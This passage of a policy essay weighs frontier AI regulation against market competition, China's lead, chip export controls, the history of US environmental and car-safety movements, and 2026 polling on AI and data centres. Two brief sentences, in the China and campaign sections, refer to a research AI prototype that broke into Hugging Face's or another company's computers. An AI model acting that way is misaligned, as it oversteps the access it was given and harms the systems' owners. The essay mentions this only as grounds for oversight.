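A developer may also skip a market. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty. Meta's main complaint in 2024 was about using Europeans' data for training, so the GDPR probably influenced the decision more than the AI Act did. Jia and colleagues also suggested that investors held back partly because they could not tell what would count as compliance. That probably does apply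 to frontier AI, since a vague safety standard could make developers hesitate even if it were cheap to meet.

### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

The GDPR helped some large firms at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and Johnson and colleagues calculated in a 2020 draft that the market had become 17% more concentrated. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that Google gained market share while most of its competitors lost it.

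Johnson and colleagues found that the overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but that it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had watched most closely.

This mechanism would be much weaker under a frontier AI law. Small vendors had the same legal duties as Google but were less able to reassure their customers, so websites dropped them. California and New York instead put most of the duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, which favours smaller ones. The thresholds should hardly discourage growth either, since $562,000 is only about 0.1% of revenue for a developer that has just reached them. The cost of computing is a far greater obstacle to new competitors. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion.

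Stricter laws could still favour established companies. If developers needed a licence, those that already knew the officials and had a compliance department would probably get one sooner. A law can also impose duties on other companies in the supply chain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed obligations on computing providers and auditors, who might have passed the cost on to smaller customers.

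The laboratories' lobbying is mixed evidence of regulatory capture. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he would support a licensing agency for powerful AI. *Time* reported the next month that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but asked Congress for mandatory rules in 2026. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, when it was already publishing a safety policy of the kind the law requires, so it had to change little to comply.

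Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials think about. The experts worried mostly that companies would get weak rules, rules with the wrong priorities, or no rules at all, and less about regulation that keeps out competitors, as in Stigler's theory. Interviews with 17 people show what those experts believe but don't measure how often companies get their way.

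Companies also have influence because they know more than the government does. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models Stanford counted in 2022. In 2021 the American government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory.

A company's choices give some clues about why it supports regulation. A company that wants an advantage will tend to support duties it already meets and its rivals do not. It will ask for federal preemption of stricter state laws and resist giving officials power over its own models. A company that sincerely supports regulation should accept some rules that burden it more than its rivals, and keep supporting them when they become inconvenient.

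By this test, Amodei's call to limit how fast AI systems build their successors is better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's support for SB 53, because the limit would restrict some of Anthropic's most valuable work. But such a limit would also help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. Support for a law that let a careful newcomer catch up would be harder to explain as self-interest.

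A rule can still be good when a company supports it for selfish reasons. DuPont supported limits on CFCs out of self-interest, and the limits helped the ozone layer. Legislators should worry more about what a company wants to remove from a bill than about why it supports the rest.

### China's rules, and how far behind it is

The fear of losing to China affects policy whether or not it is justified. Chesterman writes that governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws partly because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

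China has binding AI rules of its own. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and training data. If a service could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, this works much like prior approval. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test a model with at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

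Chinese developers already face a government check before release, which no American law in force requires. But officials mainly look for forbidden political and social content, and the 2023 measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered a Chinese version of the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. China's rules show that a country can regulate AI and still compete, but not that China would slow down to prevent a catastrophe.

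Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The leading Chinese models have mostly had open weights, so the lag for open Chinese models is roughly the same. The average is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues assumed.

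Such estimates come from benchmark scores, which have the faults that OpenAI found in its coding tests. They also compare only released models, and a company may have a much better one that it has not released.

### Would a delay use up the lead?

The table shows how much of the American lead would remain if a rule delayed American developers once and had no effect on Chinese ones. It uses the shortest, average and longest leads in Epoch's range.

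| Delay | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 13 months ahead |
| 90 days | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead | 11 months ahead |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead | 8 months ahead |
| 2 years | 20 months behind | 17 months behind | 10 months behind |

If every model had to wait 30 days for a safety review before release, the delays would not add up. A developer would fall about 30 days behind in total, provided it could work on the next model during each review. Such a review would therefore not give China the lead, but a two-year halt in the United States would, unless China also stopped or depended on American progress.

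Delays add up if developers have to stop work. Suppose American developers produce a new generation every six months, and the longest wait Amodei suggested, about three months, lengthens that to nine. Chinese developers start seven months behind and keep producing a generation every six months. They draw level after n generations, when

9n = 7 + 6n

so n is about 2.3, and the lead is gone after 21 months. This is the worst case for the rule, because it assumes that developers make no useful progress while they wait. It also assumes that Chinese developers would go just as fast without newer American models to learn from. If they partly copy those models, for example by training on their answers, slower American progress would slow them as well.

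Some rules might even protect the American lead. If a Chinese group stole an American model's weights, that lead would disappear immediately, so a law requiring better security could help the United States more than the time spent complying would hurt it.

### What chip controls do to the lead

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. He was well placed to know, but he was speaking for only one company. It is hard to measure how much of the seven-month gap the controls caused, because Chinese companies stockpiled chips, bought smuggled ones and rented computing power abroad.

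American policy has also changed repeatedly. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule addressing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

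If each of those 880,000 chips were as fast as an H100 and ran at half its rated speed, together they could perform 10^26 operations, enough to reach the threshold in the American frontier laws, in

10^26 ÷ (880,000 × 5 × 10^14) ≈ 227,000 seconds, or under three days

No single Chinese company would have had all of them, and many would have been used to answer customers' questions instead of training models. Still, the administration had approved the sale of that much computing power to Chinese buyers, even though it worries about losing months to a safety review. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on renting them remotely to Chinese companies. If the controls work, they could give American developers more time for safety checks.

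## How earlier movements won their laws and kept them

A law on frontier AI would put most of its costs on half a dozen developers and spread its benefits over everyone else. The American laws on car safety and clean air also had concentrated costs and widespread benefits, and they passed even though a well-known economic theory suggests they would not.

### Why the public usually loses

Suppose a safety rule is worth $10 to each of 300 million people and costs five firms $400 million each. The benefits come to

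300 million × $10 = $3 billion

and the costs to $2 billion, so the country is $1 billion better off with the rule. But hardly anyone will write to a senator over $10. If one letter raised the rule's chance of passing by one in a million, it would be worth a thousandth of a cent to the person who wrote it. A firm that could lower the chance by ten percentage points would save an expected $40 million, which pays for a lot of lobbyists.

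The economist Mancur Olson set out the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People breathe the cleaner air whether or not they campaigned for it, so each does best to free-ride, leaving the work to others. The five firms can free-ride on one another too, but they can also agree to share the bill, and one may have enough at stake to pay it alone. Olson thought large groups would organise only if members got something for themselves, such as a discount, or had to join.

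Some economists have tried to reconcile this theory with the environmental laws by arguing that certain businesses wanted them. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) found that this was sometimes true. In 1977 the producers and miners of high-sulphur eastern coal joined environmentalists to make new power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even where burning cleaner western coal would have been a better solution. But the coal interests could not have won without the environmentalists. Melnick argues that the businesses in such alliances, which Yandle calls the bootleggers, are usually the junior partners. They don't start the policy, and they can't keep it going for long once the campaigners, Yandle's Baptists, lose their influence.

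A campaign also doesn't have to solve the free-rider problem completely. If one person in a hundred gave the $10 that the rule was worth to them, the campaign would raise $30 million.

### Entrepreneurs and the cycle of attention

The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained how such laws get passed by sorting policies according to who gains and who pays.

| | A few pay | Many pay |
|---|---|---|
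| **A few gain** | Interest-group politics, such as unions against employers | Client politics, such as a subsidy for sugar growers |
| **Many gain** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions |

Wilson thought a law that benefits many people but makes a few firms pay needed a policy entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of people who aren't organised. The entrepreneur exposes a scandal or uses a crisis, puts the industry on the defensive, and ties the bill to something nearly everyone values, such as their children's health. The entrepreneur's reward may be fame, votes or the satisfaction of winning, so it doesn't depend on their own small share of the law's benefits, such as $10 worth of cleaner air.

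Wilson developed the theory in a 1980 book. He had sent students into government agencies to test the idea of regulatory capture for it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The book covers nine programmes, and DeLong's *Models of Regulation* notes that Wilson admitted he had not chosen them systematically. The theory is also more useful for identifying an entrepreneur afterwards than for predicting when one will appear.

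Even a successful entrepreneur has limited time before the public loses interest. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public hasn't noticed. Then a dramatic event alarms people, but they are confident that the country can fix the problem. In the third stage, they learn what fixing it would cost and that some of them would have to pay. Interest then declines, and finally attention moves to another problem, usually with the original one still unsolved.

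In 1955, the scholar Marver Bernstein described how, once the public loses interest, a regulator is left alone with the industry, tries to avoid quarrels, and eventually gives in.

But Downs also observed that the agencies and programmes people create at the height of their concern usually survive it. A movement's task is therefore to use the months of alarm to build institutions that will still work after public attention fades. It can't put this off for long. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisations were most active on an issue while public concern was at its peak or just afterwards.

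### From *Silent Spring* to the laws of 1970

Rachel Carson was a marine biologist who had worked for the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. In *Silent Spring* (1962) she argued that DDT and similar pesticides were building up in the food chain, killing birds and possibly harming people. She also objected that officials sprayed whole districts without asking the residents. She didn't want to ban every pesticide, though her critics often claimed she did. A chemical company threatened to sue her publisher, and the industry paid for a publicity campaign against the book, which helped make it famous. In May 1963 President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her.

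Carson died in 1964, eight years before the federal government banned most uses of DDT. *Silent Spring* did not quickly lead to a law, but it moved people to act. In 1967, a group of scientists and a lawyer who had gone to court to stop DDT spraying on Long Island founded the Environmental Defense Fund, which still sues and lobbies.

In January 1969 an offshore oil well blew out near Santa Barbara, and the oil covered miles of California beaches. Political scientists call this a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin visited the area that summer and came home with the idea of a national day of environmental teach-ins.

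Between 20 and 25 million people, about a tenth of the population, took part in Earth Day on 22 April 1970, according to *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023). Some 2,000 colleges and 10,000 high schools held events. A small central office sent out materials, but towns largely planned their own events. In Albion, Michigan, residents cleaned up a stretch of river that later became a park. Their leader, a geology student named Walt Pomeroy, went on to found a confederation that represented more than 100 student groups.

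The federal government was already acting on the environment before the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970, so not all of the environmental laws of that period can be credited to it. President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major projects, on 1 January 1970. In February, he asked Congress for a stronger clean air law.

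Earth Day and the publicity around it probably did more to make the clean air law strict. Clean air appealed to politicians who could agree on little else. *Beyond “Big Government”*, a law review article on the period, quotes one senator who called it "an issue that's better than motherhood". Nixon expected to face Senator Edmund Muskie, who was in charge of the bill in the Senate, at the next election, and each wanted to be the more convincing defender of clean air. In May 1970 Ralph Nader's researchers published a report accusing Muskie of being soft on polluters. Muskie's committee then produced the bill with the 90% cut and the fixed deadline that no carmaker knew how to meet, and the Senate passed it by 73 votes to 0.

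Some of the Earth Day organisers also targeted twelve members of Congress with poor environmental records, publishing a list of them as the "Dirty Dozen". Seven of the twelve lost their seats that year. The seven may have lost for other reasons, but their colleagues were still working on the Clean Air Act at the time of the defeats.

### General Motors and its private detectives

Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. Most experts at the time blamed crashes on bad driving, but Nader blamed the manufacturers, who knew how to make a crash survivable but preferred to spend the money on styling. His first chapter was about the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car whose rear suspension could make it hard to control.

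General Motors, already facing lawsuits over the Corvair, hired private detectives to look for information that would discredit Nader. They followed him and asked his friends about his politics and his sex life. Newspapers reported the story in March 1966, and later that month the company's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader before a Senate subcommittee and television cameras. In Wilson's terms, the company had created the scandal itself. Nader sued for invasion of privacy. General Motors settled for $425,000 in 1970, and he used the money to fund more investigations of companies and government agencies.

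There is a reasonable case that officials and legislators did more than Ralph Nader to win federal car safety regulation. Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman, had been holding hearings on car safety since 1956, and in 1964 he got a law passed that set safety standards for cars the government bought. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, had called crashes an epidemic in a 1959 article that blamed car design. Senator Abraham Ribicoff questioned the carmakers in July 1965, four months before Nader's book Unsafe at Any Speed came out. President Johnson asked Congress for a traffic safety law in January 1966, before the public learned that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate Nader. Nader himself had advised Ribicoff's staff, and he wrote the book while working for Moynihan at the Labor Department.

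Congress would probably have passed some safety law that year without Nader. But Johnson's bill let the government decide whether to set standards, while the final act required them. *Beyond “Big Government”* gives Nader much of the credit for the stricter version. Congress refused to add the criminal penalties he wanted. Still, nobody in either house voted against the final bill, which is hard to imagine if General Motors had left him alone.

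Afterwards Nader's reputation helped him influence Congress. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold, whom Melnick quotes, argues that Nader never really organised consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, reporters passed the labels on, and challengers used them at elections. After he had roused the public a few times, legislators had to assume that he could do it again.

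### What kept the laws going

The reformers who wrote the environmental laws had read Bernstein and knew what usually happened to regulators, so they tried to write laws that would work without an enthusiastic regulator or an attentive public.

Earlier movements kept their laws partly through deadlines. When a law sets a date by which an agency must act, anyone can check whether it has. An agency that must act only "as appropriate" can wait indefinitely, and nobody can prove that it has broken the law.

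Someone has to enforce a deadline, and the Clean Air Act let any citizen sue a polluter that broke the rules, or the EPA if it failed to do something the act required. The EPA, for example, had decided that lead was a dangerous air pollutant but put off the next step, which would have obliged it to set a national limit. The Natural Resources Defense Council, founded in 1970, took the agency to court and won in 1976 through the work of a few lawyers who had read the statute, without any sudden rise in public interest in lead. The EPA set the limit two years later.

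Nader's car safety law gave ordinary people no similar right to sue a carmaker for violating a safety standard. Mashaw and Harfst describe how the safety agency later drifted from writing standards to ordering recalls. The reformers would have predicted this contrast, but two laws aren't enough to show that citizen lawsuits caused it.

The new groups also had to pay their lawyers, at first with grants from the Ford Foundation and other wealthy patrons. Later they could collect their legal fees from the other side in some of the cases they won, and use the money for the next case. Older clubs such as the Sierra Club brought in many middle-class members, some of whom had joined for the hikes and the calendars. But Melnick thinks that in the long run most people gave because they believed in the cause, which Olson's theory has trouble explaining. The same belief kept talented staff in badly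 paid jobs for decades. A Sierra Club employee said of the industry's lobbyists that "they're mercenaries and we're true believers".

Melnick acknowledges that a group relying on small donations from worried people has to keep them worried, so it tends to exaggerate dangers and portray its opponents as villains.

Most voters stopped thinking much about air pollution, but they still supported regulating it. In 1989 about 70% of Americans agreed that environmental standards "cannot be too high" and that improvements must continue whatever the cost, though I doubt many of them meant the part about cost literally.

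The environment had lost salience, which is how much weight voters give an issue, as distinct from which side they take. But legislators had to worry that a careless vote would make it matter to voters again. One congressional aide told a reporter that members were "deathly afraid of being labeled anti-environment".

The American system of government helped too. It is hard to pass anything through Congress, so an established law is hard to repeal and equally hard to improve. Members proposed amendments to the Clean Air Act in nearly every Congress of the 1980s but passed no major ones until 1990.

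### The counter-attack

Large companies responded to their defeats by opening Washington offices, hiring their own researchers, and in 1972 founding the Business Roundtable, through which chief executives lobbied in person.

The fight over a consumer protection agency showed how much had changed. Nader had wanted one since about 1970. It would have argued the consumer's side before other agencies and in court, but it would have had no power to regulate. In effect, taxpayers would have paid for the lobbyist that Olson said the public could never organise for itself. Versions of the bill had passed one house or the other several times. In February 1978 the House rejected it by 227 votes to 189, although Democrats held about two-thirds of the seats and President Carter supported it. By then voters were more worried about inflation, and opponents could describe the agency as one more bureaucracy.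 Nader had nothing to counter them with like the road deaths and the private detectives in his car safety campaign.

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and ordered agencies, wherever the law allowed, to show that the benefits of major new rules outweighed their costs. His first head of the EPA, Anne Gorsuch, cut the agency's budget by more than a fifth and let enforcement decline. The car safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts.

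Much of this failed. State Farm, an insurance company that would have to pay for the extra injuries, challenged the cancelled rule, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not properly justified dropping it. Gorsuch resigned the same year, after the House held her in contempt for withholding documents about toxic waste. Reagan's appointees frightened so many people into joining the Sierra Club that its membership roughly doubled. But the agencies had lost staff and years of work that lawsuits could not easily restore.

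The historian Paul Sabin thinks the movement also did some of the damage itself. In *Public Citizens* (2021) he argues that Nader and his allies spent years telling Americans that their government was lazy, incompetent and in league with industry. One of their reports accused the Federal Trade Commission of alcoholism and "spectacular lassitude". Nader and his allies wanted a better government, but people who accepted their criticism were more willing to believe Reagan when he said government was the problem.

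*Beyond "Big Government"*, a review of Sabin's book, finds this only partly convincing. When Nader's groups attacked an agency, they were nearly always asking for it to have more staff or stronger powers, and they often succeeded. Reagan won after their campaigns, but that doesn't show that the campaigns helped him win. Vietnam and Watergate are likelier explanations for the loss of trust. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do right most of the time fell from about three-quarters in 1964 to about a third ten years later, and reports on the Federal Trade Commission probably had little to do with that.

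The review makes a better case against the procedures the movement left behind. NEPA lets opponents delay a good project as easily as a bad one. In August 2021 New York's transport authority said it would need about sixteen months to review the environmental effects of charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan, a plan meant to reduce traffic and pollution. Companies heavily use the freedom of information law to get commercially valuable documents. Relying on courts also leaves a movement vulnerable when the judges change. From 1972 the Supreme Court made it harder for environmental groups to bring some kinds of case, and the review argues that the groups had put so much of their moral argument into legal form that they had little else to fall back on.

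### Rain on Earth Day

This history does not prove that public protest caused anything. Strong public concern about the environment produces both demonstrations and laws, so the two could occur together even if the demonstrations had no effect.

Hungerman and Moorthy got around this by using rainfall. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rained in a given place on Earth Day, 22 April 1970, was unrelated to local politics. If Earth Day mattered, places where it rained that day should have ended up less environmentalist than places where it was dry.

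In surveys from 1977 to 1993, at least among people who had been under 20 on the first Earth Day, in April 1970, those living where it had rained that day were more likely to oppose spending on the environment. About 4 millimetres of extra rain moved the average answer by roughly a twentieth of a point on a three-point scale, about as much as growing four years older did. Rain on other days that April generally had no such effect. Of some 500 other April days tested from 1968 to 1990, only about 1% to 2% showed an effect as large.

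For adults of all ages, the result disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between communities. That might mean Earth Day worked mainly through schools, or that older people followed it on television, where local weather made no difference.

The study also reports that rainy places later had more carbon monoxide in the air and more babies with congenital abnormalities. These findings are harder to believe. The carbon monoxide result was not statistically significant in the version with the most controls. The same 4 millimetres of rain apparently lowered participation by less than one percentage point, an estimate based on 48 people who remembered demonstrating in 1970. Yet by 1975 it was associated with about 8% more carbon monoxide. Young drivers would have had to cut their emissions by about a third to account for that difference alone. Rain may also have spoiled the events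 for people who did go, but the effect still seems very large for one day of rain.

Hungerman and Moorthy say their results contradict Downs, who used the environment as his main example of an issue that fades from public attention. Both could be right, since a person can stop thinking about pollution and still favour spending money to reduce it. The study also can't show whether Earth Day helped to pass the Clean Air Act, because the act applied equally to places where it rained that day and places where it didn't.

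### Protests against other technologies

In 2023, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in protests about AI, looked at whether protesters had ever stopped or slowed a technology that powerful interests wanted. He spent 70 to 80 hours on his most thorough study, of genetically modified crops in Europe, and consulted six historians for it.

Activists had campaigned against genetically modified crops since the 1980s, but most people ignored them. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and the same year the first shipments of modified crops reached Europe. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. The disease and the cloning both made people uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing to nature, though neither involved modified crops. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to the crops rose from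 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products. Green parties had joined the governments of France and Germany, and in June 1999 five countries said they would block new approvals, which halted the process across the European Union for several years.

The companies had money and spent it, including $5 million by Monsanto on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. But the activists already had organisations in place when the public became frightened, and they needed to persuade only a few national governments, which could then block everyone else. Their success doesn't show that they were right, and the case of golden rice suggests that such restrictions can do serious harm.

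Harrison also wrote shorter studies of other technologies and estimated how much the protesters had changed the chance of each outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate targets, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancelled Harvard test, in Sweden, of equipment for dimming sunlight, 2021 | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt on new modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
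| Reagan's turn towards limiting nuclear weapons, 1980s | 20 to 40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1 to 15 |
| Tighter international limits on CFCs, 1990 | 1 to 10 |

Harrison first calculated the protests' effect as 100% minus the chance that the outcome would have happened anyway. A reader pointed out that this formula wrongly assumes the outcome was certain with the protests. If Europe had a 40% chance of halting approvals without protests and an 80% chance with them, the protests added 40 percentage points, but the formula gives 60. Harrison accepted the correction and changed his definition.

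The corrected definition is sound, but nobody can observe either probability, so the figures are informed guesses. He spent only two to five hours on each of the shorter cases and says he may have missed important facts. He also picked technologies that governments or researchers had restrained, so his cases can show that protesters sometimes win but not how often. Another reader suggested a bias in the opposite direction. When protesters stop something early, people later assume it was never going to work and don't count it as a victory.

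The ranking is more useful than the numbers. Harrison gives protesters the most credit where a government or university could easily change its policy, and less where scientists, diplomats or a manufacturer with a substitute to sell were also pressing for the change.

### What the lasting laws had in common

These conditions came up repeatedly, though not all of them may have been necessary:

- Organisations existed before the focusing event, and somebody in government already had a bill or a plan.
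- Politicians could gain by competing to be stricter, as Nixon and Muskie did.
- The law set dates and duties that a court could enforce, and let outsiders go to court.
- Professional staff stayed with the subject for decades, with an income that didn't depend on the headlines.
- Voters stayed on the movement's side after they lost interest, so that an open attack on the law could wake them up.
- Some businesses, such as the car insurers, were better off with the rules than without them.

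## Whether a public movement can carry AI regulation

Hibbard imagined a single public movement for safe AI. At the end of 2026, there is instead a collection of campaigns that formed for different reasons and often want different laws. Some have already beaten the AI industry in votes, but mostly over data centres rather than the models developers train in them.

### Who is pressing for rules

PauseAI, an international group that started in 2023, wants a pause in frontier AI development. Pull the Plug, which started in Britain in late 2025, wants citizens' assemblies with the legal power to decide how AI should develop. These assemblies are panels of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot.

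Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march that the two groups organised past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind early in 2026. About 300 people were there at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. The campaign is growing, but it is still far smaller than the first Earth Day, which drew at least 20 million people. The marchers also had very different worries. Some feared extinction, some were illustrators who said AI was copying their work and replacing them, and others were concerned about the water that data centres use.

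Parents have campaigned over chatbots that talk to children. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Campaigning parents generally want age limits, safeguards for users who talk about suicide, and liability for companies that don't provide them.

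Unions mostly want a say in how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America won limits on AI use after a 2023 strike, and the Teamsters have sought state laws requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. In a Newsweek discussion reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, described young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they were just beginning. Mamo suggested rules on AI-related layoffs but admitted it would be hard to tell when AI had caused a layoff.

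Local opponents of data centres want to stop or restrict particular buildings. They complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and usually demand a moratorium on construction.

In July 2026, employees of AI laboratories joined the public argument with a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei gave his essay almost the same title. These employees have leverage that marchers lack, because a laboratory can't easily replace them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to give a further $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation. He backed out after many of his employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

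### Where the demands meet and where they conflict

Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the London marchers that they disagreed about a lot but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Agreement on that goal is enough to hold a march, but supporters of a bill also have to agree on who must do what.

A law on children's chatbots would please many parents but wouldn't address a research model that breaks into another company's computers. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report such a break-in, but it wouldn't lower anyone's electricity bill or compensate illustrators. These demands are at least compatible, so a legislator can support all of them.

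Some of the groups involved have directly conflicting goals. Building unions want the construction jobs that data centres bring, while many neighbours don't want the data centres built. PauseAI wants frontier developers to stop, but one of them, Anthropic, is the largest donor to the main political group for stricter AI rules and needs many data centres.

The campaigns agree most easily on opposing federal preemption, because any group that has won a state law, or hopes to, would lose if Congress cancelled such laws without replacing them. Campaigners for children, musicians and AI safety all opposed the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

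They also disagree about how much to ask for at once. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said in the Newsweek discussion that he understood the idea of starting with children but thought the country needed to "go big". He wanted product liability rules and an agency able to evaluate AI systems before deployment. A law to protect children would be easier to pass, but legislators might then claim to have regulated AI and move on.

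### What pollsters asked

The best evidence of public support for regulation is fairly old. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep "rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The question usefully mentioned a trade-off, but it combined AI safety with data security, so a person who only wanted companies to protect their bank details would also have said yes.

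Most polls from the 2026 campaign were about data centres. The most quoted result comes from the November exit poll. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin cite NBC News figures showing that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues describe the subject as "AI and data centers", which suggests that more than half of voters were thinking about AI in general.

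That description is probably too broad. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) refers to "AI data centers", as does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) in its account of CBS's own exit poll. The two networks' results are probably not independent, because one firm, SSRS, conducted exit polls for a consortium of major networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. On these accounts, the pollsters asked how much data centres mattered, not about AI safety, so a voter who wanted stricter tests for frontier models had no way to say so. The answer also doesn't show whether a voter supported or opposed data centres, since someone who wanted more of them could also call them crucial.

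In a separate exit poll question about AI itself, two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. People who share that view may still disagree about whether to regulate AI, ban it or just avoid using it.

The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) asked 3,915 likely voters in late October whether new data centres were good or bad for the country. Twice as many said bad as good, even though the survey described data centres as "large facilities that house computer servers for storing and transmitting data" and didn't mention AI.

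*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in The Conversation, has the most useful evidence on people's reasons. The researchers asked 1,000 adults in August about a data centre in their own community and had them explain their answers. In their explanations, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry. Most opposition to data centres therefore doesn't clearly indicate support for AI safety rules, though the two often go together. CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were against having a data centre nearby.

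| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | Keeping AI safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| Researchers' survey, August 2026 | A data centre in your community | 65% opposed |
| NBC News, October 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | 3% said AI data centres |
| *National Pre-election Study*, October 2026 | Whether new data centres are good or bad for the country | 26% good, 52% bad |
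| Exit poll, November 2026 | How much data centres mattered to your vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Exit poll, November 2026 | Whether AI will help or harm society | About two-thirds said harm |
| Cygnal, November 2026 | What drove your vote | 1% said AI |

The exit poll's 56% and Cygnal's 1% are far apart because they measure salience in different ways. A voter can call any number of issues major but can name only one as the most important. Nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living crucial or major, so data centres ranked well behind it even in the exit poll. Reason argues that 3% is still a lot for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024, and that worry about electricity prices is part of worry about the cost of living. Both points are reasonable, but the second also means that cheaper electricity might remove much of the anger.

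Cygnal, a Republican firm, also asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election. Its chief executive said they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So AI rules seem to have wide support but low salience, much as environmental rules did in the 1980s.

### What the elections changed

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and took the Senate by 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also gained six governorships and the attorney general's offices in five states. The new members of Congress include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law.

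Mills counts 41 local ballot contests over data centres, and opponents of development won 40 of them. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), the newly elected Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all publicly promised moratoriums.

It is harder to tell whether AI helped Democrats win. The analysis in The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But voters may have adopted the view of a party they already preferred. In CBS News exit polls (2026), Trump's approval rating was 38% and most voters were unhappy about the economy, so his party would probably have lost seats anyway. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had turned against data centres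 too.

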